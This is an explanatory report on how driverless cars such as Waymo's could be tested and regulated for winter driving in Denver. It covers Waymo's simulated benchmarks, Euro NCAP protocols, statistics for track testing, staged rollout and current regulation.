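The simulated driver's response time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It increases with the ramp-up time, which is how long the surprising event takes to develop:

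response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

If the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.5 (both invented values), NIEON would respond after 0.6 seconds to a swerve with a ramp-up time of 0.4 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to a slow drift with a ramp-up time of 2 seconds. The longer delay is realistic, because a driver who sees an oncoming car drift slightly has good reason to wait before swerving off the road.

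Waymo uses a larger intercept for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. NIEON therefore responds more slowly to an oncoming car, which makes the benchmark easier for Waymo's software to beat.

In another respect, the benchmark sets a higher standard than a real driver would. Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the response with the best outcome. A human has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

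The comparison has a serious weakness on ice. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, a 2022 Waymo study, explains that NIEON inherits the behaviour of Waymo's software before the conflict. If the software is driving at 80 km/h on ice, NIEON also starts at 80 km/h, and in the worked example neither can avoid the oncoming car. The software could therefore match its benchmark even though a sensible person would have been driving much more slowly.

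Waymo deliberately tests the emergency response separately from everything that happens before it. That makes sense on dry roads, where a fast response can prevent the crash. A winter test also needs a reference driver who chooses a speed to suit the road.

### What Waymo's simulations found

Waymo described an early version of this approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues reported that the company's cars had not run off the road or hit any fixed objects. The cars still had collisions in difficult situations that other drivers had created, which the researchers called a reminder of the limits of collision avoidance.

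To study more severe cases, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, looked for every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They reconstructed the 72 that involved a passenger vehicle and were documented well enough, then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

| Driver that Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome similar |
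|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The first row shows that Waymo's software did not repeat the mistakes that led to these crashes. This matters for safety, because a car that never drifts over the line can't cause this kind of head-on crash. But the result provides no evidence about how the software responds when another vehicle drifts into its lane.

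Only the second row tests how a car responds to a vehicle that swerves into its lane. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) combined the results for both roles, starting the conflict and responding to it, when it announced that the software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle struck its car from behind. The claim is accurate, but in more than half of the simulations behind it, Waymo's software had replaced the driver who started the conflict.

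Even the 82% is hard to interpret, because the researchers selected only fatal crashes, all of which the original drivers had failed to avoid. The set leaves out emergencies in which a human driver avoided a crash, and the software might have failed in some of those. NIEON is a fairer comparison than the original drivers. Kusano and colleagues report that it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond in these reconstructed crashes, so an attentive human would apparently have prevented most of the harm too.

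The 39 simulations covered many kinds of crash, so they provide little evidence about any one kind. If five had involved a car swerving over the line and the software had avoided all five, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would still be 45%. Each crash was also simulated in only one version, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that the reconstructions relied on police reports and could be imprecise. Chandler is in the desert, so few if any of the roads would have been icy.

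#### Thousands of collision-avoidance tests

Kusano and colleagues described a much larger set of more than 13,000 scenarios, which Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user did something surprising. The potential conflict came from a vehicle in 52% of them and from a pedestrian or cyclist in the other 48%.

Most scenarios began as sensor recordings from a test track. Drivers could perform a manoeuvre at a safe distance, and engineers could then change the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording to make a collision likely. The engineers simulated the sensor data as well for scenarios too dangerous to record, such as those at high speed.

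The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the road user involved. In each group, Waymo's software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON, so good results with pedestrians, for example, could not make up for bad ones with oncoming cars. The software met the requirement, but the paper gives neither the collision rates nor a separate result for oncoming cars.

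Grouping doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose a group contains 290 oncoming-car scenarios on dry roads and ten on ice. If the software has five fewer collisions than NIEON on dry roads and five more on ice, it still meets the requirement. The icy scenarios would need their own group.

Waymo checked the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did. The track tests used soft dummies and are good evidence about emergencies involving pedestrians and cyclists, but they don't check a simulated swerve around an oncoming car.

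Road testing also revealed gaps in the set of test scenarios. The researchers reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision had the software stayed in control. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them, about a quarter, so Waymo added more. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways unexpectedly.

In all of these studies, Waymo tested its own software. Kusano and colleagues repeated the full set in simulated light fog but don't mention a slippery road. The service they were preparing for used only roads with speed limits up to 30 mph (48 km/h), well below the 80 km/h in the worked example. The results are several years old, so they don't cover Waymo's current software or range of roads.

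### An independent test of an oncoming car

The Michigan researchers have more recent results and don't work for the developer of Autoware, the driving software they tested. In their test, a car running Autoware at 8.3 m/s (about 30 km/h) met a simulated oncoming car that left its lane, and the Autoware car collided in 109 of 153 runs. Autoware had the exact position of every vehicle, and the test excluded cases where a collision was unavoidable, so the collisions came from how the software responded.

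Most of the 44 runs without a collision still had a smaller safety margin than normal. The researchers classified the approach as "aggressive", meaning that it left very little margin, in 24 of them. In another 11, the margin was somewhat larger. A test that counted only collisions would have scored all 44 as successes.

For most skills, the researchers graded difficulty by how hard the car had to brake or accelerate. For oncoming cars, they used the time available to change lanes:

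| Difficulty | Time available |
|---|---|
| Low | 2.3–8.4 s |
| Medium | 1.3–2.3 s |
| High | 0.5–1.3 s |
| Impossible | 0.5 s or less |

These categories come from human driving data, and the researchers assumed a dry road when they set the tests' physical limits. On ice, moving 2 metres sideways takes 2.0 seconds at the limit of grip, so steering would be useless in all the high-difficulty cases and most of the medium ones. Anyone who ran the same test on ice would have to recalculate which collisions are avoidable. Otherwise, they would blame the software for some that no driver could prevent.

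The Tesla that passed ten cases on the Michigan track wasn't tested with an oncoming car swerving into its lane. Stopping in time can prevent a collision with a car turning left across its path, but it may only reduce the impact if an oncoming car is heading straight for it.

### What Euro NCAP requires

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has a standard track test for oncoming vehicles. The test evaluates driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, not driverless operation. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes two versions. In one, a soft dummy car has drifted into the test car's lane, and in the other, the dummy pulls out to overtake a vehicle in front of it.

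The test car travels at between 30 and 100 km/h, in steps of 10. The dummy travels at 50 km/h when the test car is doing 50 or less, at 70 km/h when it is doing 60 to 80, and at the same speed as the test car when it is doing 90 or 100. Testers also vary how far the two cars overlap. In the overtaking version, when both cars travel at the same speed, the dummy moves 3.5 metres sideways and finishes its lane change about 1.5 seconds before the collision. If both are doing 70 km/h, they are then 58 metres apart, almost the same gap as in the worked example.

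The dummy moves quite smoothly, with a sideways acceleration of no more than 1.5 m/s². This reasonably imitates a driver who overtakes without seeing the oncoming car. It is less like a car that skids over the line, because a skidding car may rotate and be hard to predict.

Euro NCAP scores both versions by how much the test car slows down, so a car can earn points even if it still collides. Manufacturers predict the result for each combination of speed and overlap. Euro NCAP then selects a few combinations at random for a laboratory to check, including four from the standard range in each version. The random selection makes it harder to prepare a car for only a few known tests.

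The track must be dry and have a peak braking coefficient (a measure of grip) of at least 0.9. The air temperature must be above 5 °C, visibility must be more than a kilometre, and there must be no rain or snow falling. These rules make results from different laboratories comparable, but they exclude almost all the conditions that make winter driving dangerous.

The score would depend heavily on grip. If a car travelling at 70 km/h braked as hard as possible from the moment the overtaking dummy finished its lane change, it would lose about 61 km/h before the impact with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but only about 5 km/h on ice. A very good score on the track therefore shows that the system responds quickly, but not that it could prevent a severe crash on ice.

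Manufacturers can earn a few extra points for robustness, which includes working in rain and fog and with dirt, ice or moisture. For these conditions, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's field data and doesn't require a verification test. The system has to remain available, but that doesn't establish how well the car stops or steers on a slippery road.

Euro NCAP also checks for unnecessary braking. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by over 35 km/h in these tests, its manufacturer must provide evidence that the system rarely brakes without good reason in ordinary traffic. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could get an excellent score with a system that brakes hard for many harmless oncoming cars.

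### Staging the swerve on ice

A winter version of the test should start well before the oncoming car swerves, so that the test car has to choose its own speed. Suppose one test car approaches at 80 km/h and reacts in 0.3 seconds, while another approaches at 50 km/h and reacts in one second. With the worked example's gap and oncoming speed, and both cars braking on ice, the first hits at 76 km/h and the second at 48 km/h, yet a test that measured only reaction time would score the first car higher.

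Testers could then vary the gap to find the shortest one at which the car avoids a collision. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, and the test car reacts after half a second and has to move 2 metres, it needs about 54 metres on dry asphalt, 79 on packed snow and 112 on ice. These distances would be more informative than a pass at one chosen gap. Testers could also use them to measure how much a software update had improved the car, even if it still crashed in the hardest cases.

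Some runs should include oncoming cars that touch the centre line and return to their lane. In the Michigan simulation's 3.8-metre lanes, two cars driving in the middle of their lanes would pass only 1.8 metres apart. A car that swerved whenever an oncoming driver drifted slightly would do well in the emergency tests, but on ice it could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen.

Running all of this with real cars would be difficult. Kusano and colleagues note that the moving platforms under soft dummies are limited in top speed and sideways speed. Ice would probably limit them further. Engineers could run the slower versions on a frozen track and the faster ones in simulation, after checking that the simulator predicts the skids measured on the track. Reports should keep the track and simulation results separate and give the measured grip for each run.

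## What would tests have to show before winter driving could be called safe?

A winter service would have to handle other emergencies besides a car swerving into the lane. Denver is a good city for working out what a full set of tests would involve because it is the only one with both regular snow and a driverless service open to the public.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

"Waymo's cars are safe in winter" is too vague to test. Before the first run, the company could commit to something like this:

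> One named software version, on the fleet's own tyres, handles a listed set of emergencies at least as well as an attentive local driver. It does so on Denver streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, on wet roads, slush and packed snow, with at least 50 metres of visibility. In service, it has fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving the same streets in the same hours.

The claim excludes ice-covered roads, so the company would also have to show that the car recognises and avoids them. The claim still has to cover patches of ice, because a bridge can have a frozen patch when the rest of the road is only wet.

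The claim names a software version because an update can change how the car drives. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in the risk an insurer covers, and found three versions in 11 months of Waymo's crash reports. A company will also want to fix faults during the winter, and could do so without restarting the tests if it ran every update through all the simulated tests and a tenth of the track tests. An outsider should choose that tenth at random, since an update meant to smooth the ride in summer might also change how the car brakes on snow.

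### Dividing up the winter

Testers could use four surfaces: wet road, slush, packed snow, and wet road with patches of ice. They should define each by its measured friction as well as its name. Three levels of visibility would cover clear air, falling snow by day and falling snow at night. The car would then face six events:

- a stalled vehicle around a bend
- a pedestrian stepping out from behind a snowbank
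- a vehicle ahead braking hard
- a vehicle sliding through a red light
- an oncoming car crossing the centre line
- an ambulance that needs the lane

That makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 combinations, or cells. Adding three levels of traffic would make it 216.

If the car fails one test event on packed snow, such as another car sliding through a red light, the company can't exclude that event from its safety claim, because it can't control whether other cars slide. The company has to stop driving on packed snow until it has fixed the fault.

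### How many runs?

By the rule of three, 60 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 5%, and 300 put it at about 1%. Sixty identical runs would mostly show that the car is consistent, so testers should draw the speeds and distances at random from stated ranges. The bound then applies to those ranges as a whole.

Comparing the car with human drivers takes many more runs. Suppose the car succeeds 95% of the time and people succeed 90% of the time. The number of runs that each needs is:

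(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table applies these numbers to 72 cells, assuming a track team manages 20 runs a day.

| What the test has to show in each cell | Runs per cell | Runs for 72 cells | Days on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
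| Failure rate below about 5%, no failures allowed | 60 | 4,320 | 216 |
| Failure rate below about 5%, two failures allowed | 124 | 8,928 | 446 |
| Failure rate below about 1%, no failures allowed | 300 | 21,600 | 1,080 |
| 95% success for the car against 90% for people | 430 each | 61,920 | 3,096 |

With 100 cold days a year, the comparison with people would take about 31 years on one track.

Allowing no failures could also reject good cars. A car that fails once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 1% chance of completing all 4,320 runs without a failure. With 124 runs and two failures allowed per cell, the same car would have about a 98% chance of passing all the cells.

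A bad car can also pass in some cells by chance. A car that fails 5% of its runs in every cell will still complete 60 runs without a failure in about three of the 72 cells. A company that chose its claim after seeing the results could advertise those three.

### Using simulation to save track time

Simulation can reduce the number of track runs if testers repeat each track run in the simulator with the same settings. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Then:

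estimated failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (track result − simulated result)

The simulated failure rate can easily be estimated from many thousands of runs, then corrected for the simulator's errors using matched pairs of track and simulator runs. If the car fails 5% of the time, the variance of a single track result is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the track and the simulator disagree in 2% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference is 0.02. About 180 matched pairs would then estimate the failure rate as precisely as 430 track runs alone. If they disagree in more than about 5% of pairs, adding the simulator no longer improves the estimate.

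Testing all 72 cells at 180 runs each would still take 12,960 track runs. Testers could instead run only 12 cells on the track, which would take 2,160 runs, or 108 days. The developer would first submit simulated predictions for all 72 cells. An outsider would then choose the 12 to test, mostly at random but with the most slippery surface well represented.

A real weakness of the plan is that results for the other 60 cells would then depend on the simulator being as accurate there as in the 12. If a prediction turned out wrong on slush, no simulated slush results should count until the developer had corrected the simulator and it had passed on cells not used in the correction.

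### Who is the human?

The new United Nations rules on automated driving compare the car with a "competent and careful" human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on a vehicle-regulation tracking website, this concept is general, manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed better. For Denver, the comparison driver should at least be used to snow, have suitable tyres and choose their own speed.

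Testing real people is difficult because an emergency surprises someone only once. After the first pedestrian steps out from behind a snowbank, the participant will be watching for the next. Ten runs by each of 43 people would therefore provide much less evidence than 430 runs by different people. Even if every run were a surprise, one person's runs would resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1 and each person does ten runs, the required total rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 430 to about 820.

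A simulated driver like Waymo's NIEON avoids this, as long as it chooses its own speed for the road. If researchers could treat the simulated driver's 90% success rate as exact, the car would need about 240 runs per cell instead of 430. But any error in the simulated driver would then affect every comparison, so researchers should still check it against a smaller group of real drivers on snow.

### Keeping some tests secret

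The developer should know the kinds of emergency and the range of speeds in the tests, but not the exact values in every run. Otherwise, it could prepare the car for the tests without making it much better at winter driving. If the car succeeded in 97% of 300 published runs but only 88% of 300 hidden runs of similar difficulty, the gap would be about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

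Keeping test scenarios secret conflicts with publishing every failure, because a useful account of a failure reveals the scenario. Testers can resolve this by retiring each scenario once they publish it and writing new ones for the next software version.

Test teams also need to publish abandoned runs. If a lidar ices over before the start and the team sends the car back to the garage, that run belongs in the results. If a team reported 60 clean runs but had discarded another 15, counting those 15 as failures would make the failure rate 20% instead of zero.

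An outsider should run the tests, or at least watch them and receive the raw logs. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan write that a systematic programme of third-party tests for self-driving cars doesn't yet exist. A company could take part in the researchers' black-box tests without revealing its code. It might have to pay for the tests, but it shouldn't be able to choose the testers or delay the results.

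### Testing the limits

A car that drives well on packed snow still needs to detect when the road has turned to ice or the snow has become too thick to drive in. Tests should include runs in which conditions move partway through beyond those the car is designed to handle (its operational design domain). Testers could hide a frozen stretch beyond a bend, thicken artificial fog, cover a sensor with wet snow, or let unploughed snow get deeper along the road.

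A late response to falling visibility can be dangerous even if the car eventually stops. With 50 metres of visibility on packed snow, a car can safely travel at up to 48 km/h. If visibility falls to 25 metres, the safe limit drops to 32 km/h. Slowing from 48 to 32 km/h at a gentle 1 m/s² takes about 4.4 seconds and 49 metres, and throughout that time the car is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. Testers should record when the car first responds, as well as whether it stops.

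Tests should also assess where the car stops. A car that halts in the only ploughed lane, just beyond a bend, may not have reached a minimal risk condition. A good stop leaves room for a plough or an ambulance and gives drivers behind enough warning to slow down on a slippery road. Passengers also need somewhere safe to wait, since getting out on a dark road at −15 °C could be more dangerous than the snow.

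Regulators are still working on this. The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". In September, a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) raised open questions about how to define it, how to assess its risks and what the car must do afterwards. Another British paper discussed possible new requirements for when expected remote help doesn't reach the car.

Remote help could easily run short in a storm. If 100 cars stopped at once and each needed half an hour of help from one of ten staff, the last passenger would wait about five hours. A test with one car wouldn't reveal this, so the company should also rehearse a sudden withdrawal of the whole fleet.

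For each kind of boundary, 300 runs without a missed warning would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1%. The testers also need 300 runs in which conditions stay within the limits, because otherwise a car that pulled over whenever it snowed would get a perfect score. A car that stopped unnecessarily in 15 of those runs, or 5%, would make 100 needless stops on a snowy day with 2,000 trips if the rate stayed the same.

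### Moving onto the road in stages

Good results on the track would justify a limited service. They wouldn't show that the car has fewer crashes than people, because the list of events will have missed something. The company could widen the service in stages:

| Stage | Conditions | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every condition in the claim | A specialist at the wheel |
| 2 | Light snow, ploughed streets, daylight | Nobody |
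| 3 | Light snow, ploughed streets, day and night | Passengers |
| 4 | Slush and packed snow, daylight | Passengers |
| 5 | Every condition in the claim | Passengers |

The company should publish a stopping rule before each stage begins. For example, it could suspend the stage after three injury crashes in the first 100,000 miles on snow days. A fleet that crashed at the human rate estimated earlier for such days, about 5.8 injury crashes per million miles, would trigger this rule about 2% of the time. A fleet with ten times that rate would trigger it about 93% of the time.

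If the first injury reveals a fault that the whole fleet shares, such as software that mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the company should stop driving in those conditions that day rather than wait for a third injury. It should resume only after it has fixed the fault and repeated the relevant tests.

A hundred cars driving 150 miles each per day would cover 100,000 miles in about seven snowy days, so a stage could last only a few weeks. The claim about injury crashes would take longer to establish. If the company allows two injury crashes, it needs about 1.1 million miles on snow days to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5.8 per million miles. The same hundred cars would need about 73 snowy days, or between two and three Denver winters, to drive that far. Until then, the company could truthfully say that its cars had passed their track tests and had not triggered a stopping rule,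 but not that they were safer than human drivers in snow.

Near misses could provide earlier warnings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, European Commission research tested several warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people's driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is promising, but a gap that is comfortable on dry asphalt may be far too short on snow, so researchers would have to recalibrate it by surface.

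Forecasts based on data from other cities can't replace winter test miles. Jang's model, which leaves out snow, predicted 0.98 reported crashes per million miles for Denver, with a wide 95% interval of 0.20 to 3.94. That prediction is far below the average rate in the cities whose data Jang used.

#### Reporting by weather

Every month, the company should publish its driverless miles and its crashes, broken down by road surface, visibility and software version. It should list all crashes regardless of fault and count near misses by a published definition. It should also report every stop that blocked a lane, and the hours when it suspended service and why. Readers could then tell whether a good record in snow came from driving well or from not driving when it snowed.

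The cars already estimate grip and visibility as they drive, so recording the miles driven in each condition should be fairly easy. An outsider would need to check the company's condition labels against road sensors and weather records, because a company could improve its packed-snow record by labeling some of the worst packed snow as ice.

The crash rate for human drivers may be harder to measure. Police records give the time and place of each crash, but the city would also need hourly traffic counts on the same streets. Without them, researchers would have to use the rougher snow-day rate.

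### What the law requires in late 2026

#### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two sets, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a separate agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how much of that regulation to put into national law.

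Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

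The UN rules center on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft before its adoption, reports that manufacturers must define the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, and show that their simulations are credible. They must also monitor the cars in service and report safety problems, and authorities can demand further tests.

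This covers much of the Denver plan, but the draft sets no quantitative performance requirement. It requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Under amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, even the detailed track-test provisions apply only when an authority requires or conducts such tests.

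This flexibility makes sense because one fixed test couldn't suit both a shuttle in Singapore and a robotaxi in Oslo, and manufacturers would design for the test. But much depends on the official who reads the safety case. A strict official could ask for hundreds of runs on packed snow, while another might accept a simulation and a few demonstrations. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

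#### American federal rules

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but there is no federal performance standard for automated driving. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

Companies must report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since June 2025. In 2026 the agency asked to extend the reporting programme, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The amended order raised the reporting threshold closer to the one police use for human drivers, as Teoh and colleagues explain. This should make comparisons easier, though Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the order dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

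The order still doesn't require mileage, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a crash rate for snow.

A national standard is some way off. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office includes a plan for "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving skills, but NHTSA is still only preparing to ask for comments. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. In June 2026, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving cars, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

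No federal performance standard yet covers keeping a driverless car's sensors clean, although in a snowstorm the car needs clean sensors as much as a person needs a clean windscreen. When NHTSA let Zoox deploy its robotaxi commercially, it exempted the car from parts of eight standards, including those for defrosting and wiping the windscreen. That exemption is reasonable because no driver looks through the glass.

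#### Colorado

Colorado asks for even less evidence. According to Denver7, city officials told a Denver council committee that Waymo ticked a box certifying that its technology was safe, without input from any public official. The state's utilities commission had no application form for driverless cars, so it gave Waymo a permit for "luxury limousines". Denver can't revoke the permit or impose its own test. State lawmakers could change this in 2027.

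#### Industry standards

ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a working camera that can't tell black ice from wet asphalt. ISO 34502 provides a framework for using scenarios to test how a system handles such hazards. UL 4600 sets out how to assess a safety case.

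All three standards would help a company organise the Denver tests, but they don't set a required success rate on packed snow or require the company to publish its results. Liu and colleagues add that the standards concentrate on the vehicle's own systems, and that testers also need to examine how the vehicle affects surrounding traffic.

### Would the tests cost lives?

The strongest objection to requiring these tests is that Waymo's cars already crash far less often than human drivers. If that advantage carries over to snow, waiting for test results leaves people in more dangerous cars on snowy days. In most places, people can also drive through a blizzard without ever having taken a driving test on ice.

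As a rough calculation, suppose 100 cars would drive 450,000 miles on snow days in one Denver winter, replacing the same number of miles by human drivers. If Waymo keeps its usual advantage, its cars would have about one injury crash per million miles, compared with 5.8 for human drivers, and waiting a winter would cause about two extra injury crashes. If the cars are instead five times as dangerous as people in snow, starting at once would cause about ten extra. If these are the only two possibilities, waiting would lead to fewer expected injury crashes when the chance that the cars are that dangerous is above about 17%.

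Nobody outside the company has good evidence on whether the true probability is above or below 17%. Two extra injury crashes are a serious harm, so a demand for near-perfect cars would be hard to defend. Under the Denver claim, the car only has to do at least as well as an attentive driver in emergencies and have fewer injury crashes than people do.

The tests also don't have to delay the whole service. Waymo can keep carrying passengers on dry and rainy days, when its advantage is well established, and add light snow before packed snow. With 30 snowy days a year, even a ban on all snow service would affect only about 8% of days. Gradual expansion also has a federal precedent. According to Hunton, NHTSA's exemption for Zoox lets the agency issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. A similar authorization could add one surface or level of visibility at a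 time.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because the remaining 8% of days include some of the most dangerous for human drivers. If robotaxis are especially good in snow, the delay does the most harm on those days. People who have given up their cars may also be stranded, or ride with someone who shouldn't be driving.

Skipping the tests could cause a longer delay, though. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving Uber in 2018 and another involving Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. If a robotaxi slid into a child on a Denver street and it emerged that nobody had tested the car on that surface, the company might lose its service in Phoenix as well.

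Requiring 1.1 million miles in snow before allowing any snow service would therefore be a mistake, since Waymo can collect driverless miles only by running driverless cars. Track tests can come first, and a few months of them could move the probability well away from 17% in either direction. If the results are good, Waymo should be able to start in light snow this winter or next, with a stopping rule in place, and count the miles as it goes.
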